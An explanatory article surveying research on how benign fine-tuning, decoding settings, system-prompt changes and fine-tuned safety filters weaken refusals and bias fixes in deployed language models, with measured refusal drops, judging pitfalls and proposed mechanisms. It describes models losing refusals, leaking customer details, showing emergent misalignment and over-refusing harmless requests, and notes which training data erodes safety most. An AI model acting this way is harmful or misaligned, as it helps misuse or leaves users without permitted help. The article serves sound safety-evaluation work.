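# How fine-tuning, software updates and decoding changes undo safety and bias fixes in deployed language models

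## What a deployed model consists of, and what counts as a regression

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a deployed model is one that people use through a chat site, an app or a company's internal software. Developers usually test a model for safety before they release it, but they and others keep changing it afterwards. They train it further on their own data, compress it to save memory, move it to new software, adjust its settings or replace it with a newer version. Each of these changes can bring back a behaviour that earlier work had reduced, such as helping with dangerous requests or judging people by their sex or religion. This is easy to miss because the model often performs its usual tasks as well as before, or better.

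In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case. They further trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on a general set of harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop few teams would treat as an emergency. But on prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that relied on a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

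The assistant was already bad at fair lending before anyone trained it on loans. The test was probably small. Every fair-lending percentage is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, so there may have been only about two dozen prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could be luck, but biased justifications rose from 16 to 23, which is less likely to be. Fine-tuning also reduced refusals outside lending. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models tuned on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support, the kind of customer-service logs developers might use. On a set of adversarial prompts, the models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

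### How a model produces text, and what training changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from those probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the computation to pick another. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely.

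A model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other text, so the decoding method can affect whether it refuses. Suppose that after a dangerous request, a model assigns 95% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 5% to one that leads to help. With greedy decoding it will refuse every time, but if it samples from the same probabilities, it will start to help in about one in twenty attempts.

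The scores depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program changes the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller and narrower set of examples. It is usually called benign fine-tuning when the new examples contain nothing harmful and the only aim is to make the model better at a task.

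Few teams can afford to retrain every weight, so many use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added on top:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 65,536. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, applied LoRA at that rank to the attention layers of three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights, and trained only 0.24–0.41% of the total. The original weights stay on disk, so a team can restore the old model by detaching the added matrices. While those matrices are attached, the model runs on W′, so freezing W does not guarantee that the model keeps its earlier behavior.

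### The parts that fix behaviour

A deployed model's behavior depends on more than its weights. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a language-model system to include prompts, safety policies, document retrieval, memory, tools, monitoring and the human operators. Seven parts matter most to whether a safety fix survives a change. The last column below describes common practice, which has exceptions.

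| Part | What it does | Who can change it | Whether users hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the score of each possible next token | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them | Often through a new version name, but not reliably |
| Chat template | Sets the markers and layout in which software writes a conversation before the model reads it | The developer, or whoever runs an open-weight model | Rarely |
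| System prompt | Puts standing instructions ahead of the user's message | The company that runs the app | Seldom |
| Decoding settings | Control how the software picks tokens and when it stops | The app's builder; sometimes the user | Seldom, unless the user sets them |
| Serving software | Runs the model and returns its output | Whoever hosts the model | Almost never |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each number; quantisation cuts the bits to save memory | Whoever hosts or packages the model | Often for downloads, seldom for hosted services |
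| Filters | Check requests or answers with separate programs | The company that runs the service | Varies by company |

Many people change model weights. *Safety Direction Adapter (2026)* counted about 2,700 public models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, that were tagged as derivatives of four small open-weight models. Another organisation can deploy any of these without repeating the original safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers in this position probably do not know that their model has become less safe. This is their judgement rather than a survey result, but it fits the credit case, where the score on the general test barely changed.

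Customers of a hosted model can face regressions even when they have changed nothing themselves. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) pointed out that providers often silently update the models behind their APIs, and that these updates can make customers' software worse.

Products from the AI company Anthropic show that a deployed model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In Fable, classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and estimated that it affects under 5% of sessions. Within two days of launch, the company had also changed the behaviour of another safeguard, aimed at people building rival frontier models,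 according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic has continued to sell one model with two levels of safeguard, most recently with the pair announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The June card also reports that the new model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, and left changes to the weights for future releases. The rewritten prompt applies only on that site, so another company that builds on the same model with its own system prompt would have to write an equivalent.

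### How safety behaviour gets in

A pretrained model continues nearly any sort of text, pleasant or not. Developers then shape it in stages, starting with instruction tuning, in which they train it on example requests paired with good answers. For some dangerous requests, the good answer is a refusal. In preference training, they collect pairs of answers with the better one labeled, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more probable relative to the worse. Debiasing uses similar methods to reduce stereotyping, such as extra training on examples in which a person's group doesn't affect the answer. Unlearning trains the model to lose one collection of text while trying to keep its performance on another steady. Finally, developers add filters and system prompts, which don't change the weights.

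None of the training methods directly removes a skill from the model. Preference training, for example, rewards the model for making a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, and the model can fully meet that goal while retaining the knowledge needed to give the harmful answer.

A second case from Seth and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam stayed about level (52.5% before, 50.6% after). The model began to answer questions about making illegal substances. It is unlikely to have learned how from the consultations, and Seth and colleagues warn against reading lower refusal rates in their fine-tuned models as a sign of new hazardous knowledge. More likely, the model could already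 answer such questions, and fine-tuning weakened its tendency to refuse.

Unlearning is meant to go deeper than refusal by erasing knowledge from the model. Seth and colleagues note that its methods may only suppress that knowledge, since other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned hazardous behaviour with light fine-tuning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this: the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, with no barrier between them, so an update meant for one can overwrite the other.

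Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a filter that runs as a separate classifier, although the filter may then have more to catch. But a team that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines has no filter unless it adds one.

### How a safety test works

Testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and label each answer. The refusal rate is the fraction of requests the model declined. People cannot read thousands of answers after every change, so a second language model, called a judge model, usually labels them as safe or unsafe, or as refused or answered.

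Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, assembled 1,840 such requests from four sources and ran two judges over the answers. One judge labelled whether the model had complied, and the other, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled whether the answer was harmful. The two measures did not match. A model can take up a risky question but reply only with warnings and a helpline number, which counts as compliance without harm. For medical questions, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, had a judge score four things: whether an answer was unsafe, whether it gave actionable harmful instructions, how adequate any refusal was, and whether the reply offered a safe alternative.

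A high refusal rate can also be a bad sign, because a model that declined every request would score 100% and be useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests that sound alarming. Over-refusal needs a separate figure, so Seth and colleagues keep it out of their main average.

Some judging errors look like a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, after which some of them answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to hold a conversation looked dangerous. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 24 phrases such as "I cannot", but the matching at first failed whenever a model typed a curly apostrophe where the list had a straight one. For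 one Llama model, this error multiplied the apparent rate of harmful answers several times over, falsely suggesting a collapse in safety. With the apostrophes corrected, the rate of harmful answers from the safety-trained models rose by only about three percentage points on average.

The choice of requests matters as much as the judge. In Seth and colleagues' comparisons, one medical fine-tune of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another widely used set. A refusal rate is therefore of little use without the name of its test. Paramkusham's description is usable because it specifies 200 HarmBench requests put directly, in each model's own chat template, with greedy decoding, answers of at most 256 tokens, and 16-bit numbers.

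### Drift and regression

Engineers use the word "drift" for different kinds of change. In older machine-learning usage, it usually means a change in the incoming data. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's payments gets worse because customers now pay differently. With language models, it more often means that the model itself has changed, because someone fine-tuned it or put a new version behind the same name. Behaviour can also shift when the weights stay the same but something around them changes, such as the system prompt, the temperature setting or a software library. As applied to safety fixes, "model drift" includes changes to the weights and to the setup around them, but not changes in the incoming data.

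This distinction affects how long a test result stays valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the current routine as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and then deploying it. Because the weights don't change during conversations with users, it says, an evaluation stays valid until the next update. Features that look up documents or past chats fit this description, since they add text to the model's input without changing its weights. The description is right about the weights, but it overstates how long an evaluation holds for the system people use, because a provider can change a safeguard two days after launch.

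Drift on its own is neither good nor bad. A regression is narrower: a safety, security or fairness property that an earlier version had and a later one has lost, wholly or in part. To establish one, somebody has to compare two named configurations on the same test. Write C for a configuration, meaning the full list of parts in the table above, and R(C, T) for the share of the harmful requests in test T that it refuses. The change from the old configuration to the new one is then

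ΔR = R(C_new, T) − R(C_old, T)

and a regression in refusals is a negative ΔR too large to be noise, which is a matter for statistical tests. For the credit assistant ΔR was −4.0 percentage points on the general requests and −8.3 on fair lending. For bias, a measure such as the share of answers that rely on a protected attribute takes the place of R, and a rise is the bad direction.

Identifying both configurations can be difficult. Li and colleagues found that Meta's general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions, while a medical model that they treat as its fine-tuned descendant gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. For another medical version of the same Llama model, the figure was 4.8%. The increase to 61.2% is a regression only if that medical model was fine-tuned from the chat model. If its makers started from Meta's raw pretrained weights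 instead, it never had the chat model's refusals. It would be just as unsafe for patients, but the remedy would be to add safety training rather than to look for what had removed it.

Identifying a deployed model also means specifying its surroundings, such as the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with safety instructions in the system prompt. The weights were the same in both cases, so a customer needs to know which result applies to the product they use. The card states which configuration each section tested.

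*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software (2026)* proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases and past failures that runs again whenever the model version, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The same checks apply to the old and new outputs. They flag breaches such as a weakened refusal or a worse bias score, but allow the wording to differ, since two good refusals need not match. Ordinary software testing expects the same input to give the same output, which is one reason Ma and colleagues argued that regression testing needed rethinking for language models.

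A task score cannot replace such a suite. *SAFE-DRIFT (2026)* reports that fine-tuning on coding examples made a model better at Python and raised its score on a test of stereotypes. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that changes in safety after harmless training in nine languages did not track general ability.

A service can become less safe even if its refusal rate doesn't change. Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, but the new one answers five that the old one refused and refuses five that the old one answered. ΔR is then zero, but there are ten flips, meaning items on which the verdict differs between versions. If the five new answers explain how to poison someone and the five new refusals concern rude jokes, the service has become more dangerous.

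## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies fine-tune chat models to make them better at a particular job. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests when the new examples contain nothing harmful. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune at the time through a paid service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat.

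They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Training lasted one epoch, or a single pass through the data. They tested with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored a 5.

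After Qi and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, the rates rose a little less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. When they trained Llama to answer questions about images, the share of its answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 0% to 18.8%. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

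Even the worst of these models gave a fully harmful answer to fewer than a third of the requests, and training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Both models' refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, whichever harmless dataset they had trained on. A bank that looked only at the average would therefore underestimate its exposure to fraud.

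Larger weight changes at each step and smaller batches also generally weakened refusals more. Extra epochs did not necessarily do so, perhaps because the models overfitted and became worse at everything, including answering harmful requests.

Both models are now long out of date, but newer safety training hasn't solved the problem in the models that researchers have tested most in 2025 and 2026. Those are open-weight models with eight billion weights or fewer. Researchers have published much less evidence on the largest commercial models.

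### One recipe on four models

Seth and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison. They fine-tuned four newer chat models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with the same recipe, one epoch of LoRA at rank 16 on the attention layers. The training data covered up to five domains: mathematics, code, general instructions (again from Dolly), medicine and law. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests, totaling about 4,000 requests. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

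| Model | Mean refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned checkpoints refused less often than before, and the other stayed level. Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered them by at least 26 points in every model. The effect of code was the hardest to predict, since it barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but lowered the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%. A developer who had tried code only on Qwen would have concluded that it was safe to train on.

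Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once, all with the same random seed. They also built SafeTune, a library for repairing this kind of damage, so they have some interest in finding that the damage is common. Chance could easily explain a change of 0.3 points and perhaps one of 2.8, but hardly a fall of 64.5. A more serious limit is that they trained every model with the same settings, whereas a real team would adjust them until the model did its job well. They acknowledge that longer training or a different rank might change the pattern.

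The averages also hide large differences between tests. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B had a far higher refusal rate on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Part of that gap may come from the judging. Seth and colleagues used a trained judge model for HarmBench, but for AdvBench they checked whether the answer opened with a standard refusal phrase. A vague, useless reply that never says "I cannot" could therefore pass HarmBench and fail AdvBench. The gap was reversed for their clinical assistant, built on the smaller Llama, which refused 81.5% of AdvBench requests after fine-tuning but only 57.5% of HarmBench requests.

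### Longer training can reverse some of the loss

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets for five epochs instead of one, and used Llama Guard to label the answers after each epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first epoch or two and then less common again. By the end, the two eight-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as when they started, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-1B, ended less safe on average.

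The later checkpoints matter more in practice because they were generally the most accurate at the task, so a team would probably deploy them. After training on school mathematics, the most accurate version of Llama-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the test requests, up from 5.1% before fine-tuning. The rate rose from 6.8% to 7.0% for Qwen-8B and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen-4B. Training on science questions with worked reasoning made Llama-8B slightly safer, lowering its rate of harmful answers to 3.6%.

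The main results of Qi and colleagues and all the results in the SafeTune table come from one epoch of fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* also concentrates on one-epoch models, because safety changed most sharply in them, although the same experiments also ran for three epochs. The best-known figures may therefore describe models near their least safe point.

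These results don't establish that a team can restore safety simply by training for longer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered, and they mainly measured harm, not refusal. Between the first and fifth epochs of training on Alpaca, Llama-1B gave fewer harmful answers but complied with more of the requests overall. Harm results can also depend on the test. After mathematics training, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of requests (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (BeaverTails-Intent).

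### Published medical and legal models

Laboratory fine-tuning may not resemble how developers tune the models they release. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal models and versions made under controlled conditions, together with the originals. They found large changes in safety test results, and a model would frequently improve on some tests and get worse on others. They conclude that a safety assessment of the original model is a poor basis for judging models built on it, which holds whether results improve or worsen on average.

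Medicine is the best-studied field, but it is unclear whether medical fine-tuning makes models more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models violated safety rules less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Google's MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

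Other comparisons give clearer evidence of harm. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese, using three-turn conversations. II-Medical-8B, a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B, scored 4.50 for safety, against 5.60 for the original. The gap was wider at 32 billion weights, 4.85 against 6.40, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including handling contradictions in safety-critical cases.

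All three of these drops are in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but Qwen3-4B was the model that code training barely affected in Seth and colleagues' experiments, so fragility in that family is a weak explanation. A more likely reason for the disagreement is that the makers of medical models used different data and methods, and some may have included safety examples. Comparing two published models shows which is safer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

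The same caution applies to *Safety Direction Adapter*, which includes an audit of public models related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Eight of them scored on average 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's chat version. Much of this gap has causes other than harmless fine-tuning. One of the eight is Meta's raw pretrained model, which scored 17.5 points lower because it never had the chat version's safety training. Another was altered to remove its refusals. A third, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored 14.2 points lower, and its other scores are so close to the raw model's that its makers may have started from the raw model.

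The remaining five, which include models for code and for calling software functions, averaged about one point below the chat model, ranging from 5.7 points worse to 6.2 points better. A second group, based on Qwen3-1.7B, had no average loss of safety. Both results are much milder than the falls of 20 to 60 points in the SafeTune table. However, the groups are small, and the researchers picked well-documented models instead of a random sample. Developers who document their work well may also take more care with safety.

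The audit also measured over-refusal, or how often models refuse harmless requests. The code model's safety score fell by 3.1 points, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests that sound alarming rose by 12.6 points. It seems to have become more willing to answer in general, which its users may have welcomed. The fine-tuned models in the Qwen group became less willing to answer, and their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests.

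### Training and testing in other languages

A team that adapts a model for Brazil or India may still test its safety in English, because most public test sets are in English. The multilingual study shows how this can go wrong. The researchers generated 1,000 harmless exchanges in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models separately on each version, then tested each fine-tuned model with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on. The content was nearly the same in every version, so differences between the results come mainly from the language.

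Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed its results on the English test. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. An English test would not have shown this increase, because fine-tuning in other languages generally made this model refuse more in English.

The pattern was reversed in Llama-3.2-1B after training in Hindi. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but fell from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. So testing only in the local language isn't enough either if users can switch to English.

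The fourfold figure is the most extreme case. The original models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, so a modest increase in percentage points can look large as a multiple. The training was also more forceful than in many other studies, with a LoRA scaling factor α/r of 8, while Seth and colleagues used 2. When the researchers reduced it to 2 for the smallest Gemma model, training in English still raised compliance from 30.2% to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% at the original setting.

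Some models refused more after fine-tuning, which doesn't always mean they became safer. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 42.3% of the harmful requests in Hindi before it was trained in Hindi, and 4.8% afterward. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests in English, so the researchers suspect that training damaged the model. If they had tested only harmful requests, it would have looked like the safest model in the group.

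### Personal information in customer data

Customer-service logs, an obvious source of training data, are full of names, contact details and booking references. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, the booking-support study, compares versions of the same messages with and without personal information. Refusals weakened most when the personal information was left in. Models trained on it also repeated personal details while answering harmful requests, and such replies reached double-digit percentages.

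A third version of the training swapped the roles in the conversations. This reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably bring refusals back.

The study recommends thoroughly removing personal information as a safety measure as well as a legal duty. The leaks alone would justify this advice. The link to refusals is more surprising, because there is no obvious reason why a customer's phone number should affect whether a model helps with a crime. Until someone repeats the result on other data, a team should not assume that cleaned logs are safe to train on. Even clean text on a harmless subject can weaken refusals, as Dolly did in all four of Seth and colleagues' models.

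### Safety filters

A separate filter can catch some of what a weakened model lets through, but many filters are themselves language models, and a company may fine-tune its filter for its business. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three such filters on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and WildGuard went from 35% to 5%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also deteriorated, but by their internal measures it kept more of its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests than Granite Guardian did.

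On a test of only 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to zero after training, and WildGuard went from seven to one. Granite Guardian's drop is too large to put down to luck, but its meaning is less clear. Hossain and colleagues used keywords to sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous ones. All of Granite Guardian's replies after training were ambiguous, so it had stopped working as a filter but had not started to help with harmful requests.

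Counting refusals is an odd way to test a filter, whose job is to label requests. WildGuard scored 35% before any training, which suggests that the test missed much of what the filter could do. Alpaca is also an unlikely choice of training data for a filter, because it teaches a model to carry out instructions. A company would more likely use labelled requests from its own field, which might do much less damage.

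The experiment still matters in practice, because if the surrounding software blocks only the requests the filter explicitly flags, a filter that starts producing irrelevant text will let everything through. Nobody would notice this from the main model's refusal rate, because the main model hasn't changed. A fine-tuned filter therefore needs its own test, using harmful and harmless requests and the exact output format the software expects.

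### Unlearned knowledge and prompt injection

If unlearning really removes knowledge, it should survive fine-tuning better than refusals do. Seth and colleagues cite a study by Jakub Łucki and others as evidence against this. That study was an adversarial test, so it shows that unlearned behaviour can return, but not how often an ordinary customer's training would restore it.

Fine-tuning could unintentionally restore unlearned knowledge in two ways. The new data might contain some of the removed material, as when a laboratory trains a model on its own notes about pathogens. Or training on something unrelated might disturb whatever was suppressing the old knowledge. Screening the data would help only in the first case. In the second, the developer would have to repeat the original unlearning test after each round of training. Testing refusals instead would not be enough, because a model can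 refuse a question that it is still able to answer.

Prompt injection is another weakness that refusal tests can miss. It occurs when a model follows instructions in a document, email or web page as if they had come from its user. A model might decline every openly criminal request and still forward a private file because an email contained instructions to do so. This matters most for agents, which read outside material and can act on it.

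There is little evidence on whether benign fine-tuning makes this worse. Seth and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, which arrives through outside material, among the threats they did not evaluate. The audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* includes 251 prompt-injection tests, but they are one of five sets averaged into its safety score, so the score could hide a loss or gain in resistance. For now, a company that fine-tunes an agent has little published work to rely on and would need to run its own tests before and after fine-tuning.

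### When the training data is flawed

The training data discussed so far was harmless, apart from the personal details in the customer logs. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, a model that handles both text and images, on harmful data from narrow fields, and the misalignment spread to unrelated tasks. Misalignment increased with the LoRA rank. At rank 128, the model's misalignment score was about 71 on tests that included images and about 41 on text-only tests.

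Emergent misalignment doesn't explain the results for Alpaca or Dolly, where models lost refusals after training on harmless data. A team can reduce the risk of emergent misalignment by removing bad examples, but that doesn't help when the data has none. In practice a team may not know which problem it has, since thousands of real support conversations will probably include some bad advice.

Researchers can look for emergent misalignment by asking a model open questions far from its training. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tested the booking assistants with philosophical questions from emergent misalignment research. The assistants often steered the conversation back to bookings, and those trained on personal information sometimes gave out customers' details in answers that had nothing to do with bookings.

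## Why harmless training data can undo safety training

The Alpaca and Dolly datasets don't teach a model to help criminals, yet Qi and colleagues and later researchers found that training on them weakened refusals. This is more puzzling because refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

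A model with n weights can be represented as a point in n-dimensional space, and fine-tuning moves that point. Suppose refusal depends on d directions in this space. If fine-tuning moved the model in a random direction, only about d/n of the squared length of the move would lie along those directions. With 1,000 such directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million, so fine-tuning would barely affect refusal. Springer and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument, then point out that real models don't behave this way. Either fine-tuning doesn't move models at random, or the sensitive directions are not as few, fixed and separate as they look.

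### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This may be enough to explain the loss of refusals, since the new data never rewards a refusal and training gradually overwrites the behavior.

Fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals much faster than its other skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on 256 examples, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 74.0% to 70.9%, while its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from zero to 72.4%.

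General knowledge may be unusually robust, so a fairer comparison is with a skill the model learned as recently as refusal. Guo and colleagues trained other copies of their models on science questions, then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen and from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's loss is substantial, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples its MMLU score was close to chance. Forgetting is clearly part of what happens, but it doesn't explain why the models lose the ability to refuse first.

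### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests that refusals might be so easy to undo because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position in an answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The models differed mainly over the first few tokens. The researchers could also make a model without safety training about as safe as one with it just by making simple refusal phrases more likely at the start of an answer.

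If this is right, harmless data could weaken safety training through the way its answers begin. Answers in datasets like Alpaca nearly always start by helping, so training on them makes helpful openings more probable, and a model that has begun to help tends to continue. This might also be why training on mathematics did less damage than training on general instructions in the SafeTune experiments, since a worked sum doesn't begin much like an answer to a harmful request, but that is a guess.

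Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples broke Llama's refusals, they made its answers start with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the fine-tuning. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version that had received only 256, so a good part of the damage to that version was not in the opening words.

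*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) made the idea more precise by listing the individual tokens whose probability differs most between a safety-trained model and its base when it answers harmful questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and reach a decision before answering. The effect of training then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, so the usual training methods cause the concentration in the first few tokens, and other methods can change it.

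These findings only partly explain why harmless data can undo safety training. They identify the few tokens where safety training is vulnerable, but do not fully establish how training on unrelated data affects those tokens. The effect of helpful openings is one possible explanation.

### Harmful movement from harmless examples

Perhaps a few harmless examples do nearly all the damage and most do none. For each example, training computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that would raise the model's error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradient for a harmless example points against the gradient for safety data, learning the example undoes some of the safety training. Groups led by Luxi He and by Zihan Guan each found harmless subsets of the Alpaca dataset that were especially damaging.

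Guo and colleagues tested whether the remaining examples are safe. They ranked the Alpaca examples by each group's method and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the least conflict. The rate of unsafe answers was 53–55% with He's method and 62–71% with Guan's, compared with 63–83% for random examples. In one version, Guan's low-conflict examples did more damage than the random ones. Avoiding conflict therefore helps somewhat at best. However, the rankings are relative, so even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict with safety. The test is evidence against a few bad examples being the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out conflict in general as an explanation.

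Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that the choice of examples mattered far more. They scored each example by how much one training step on it would move the model towards a harmful version of itself rather than a safer one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on each of five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples. From the highest-scoring set to the lowest, the rates of unsafe answers were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. In the same comparison, He's gradient method ranked the examples poorly. The set it rated riskiest produced only 3.5% unsafe answers, while its middle set produced 38.7%.

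Guo and Wang may disagree partly because Guo and colleagues changed every weight, while Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. When Wang's group tried full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, the gap between the riskiest and safest sets shrank, with 10.7% for the riskiest and 2.6% for the safest.

Wang and colleagues' scores rest on a broader explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning gradually carries a model in a harmful direction. They constructed this direction by training a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracting the original weights from the result. To get a safety direction, they did the same with a copy trained to prefer safe answers. During harmless fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction:

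p(t) = ⟨θ(t) − θ(0), V⟩ / ‖V‖

Here θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, V is the chosen direction and ‖V‖ is its length. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the movement and V point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

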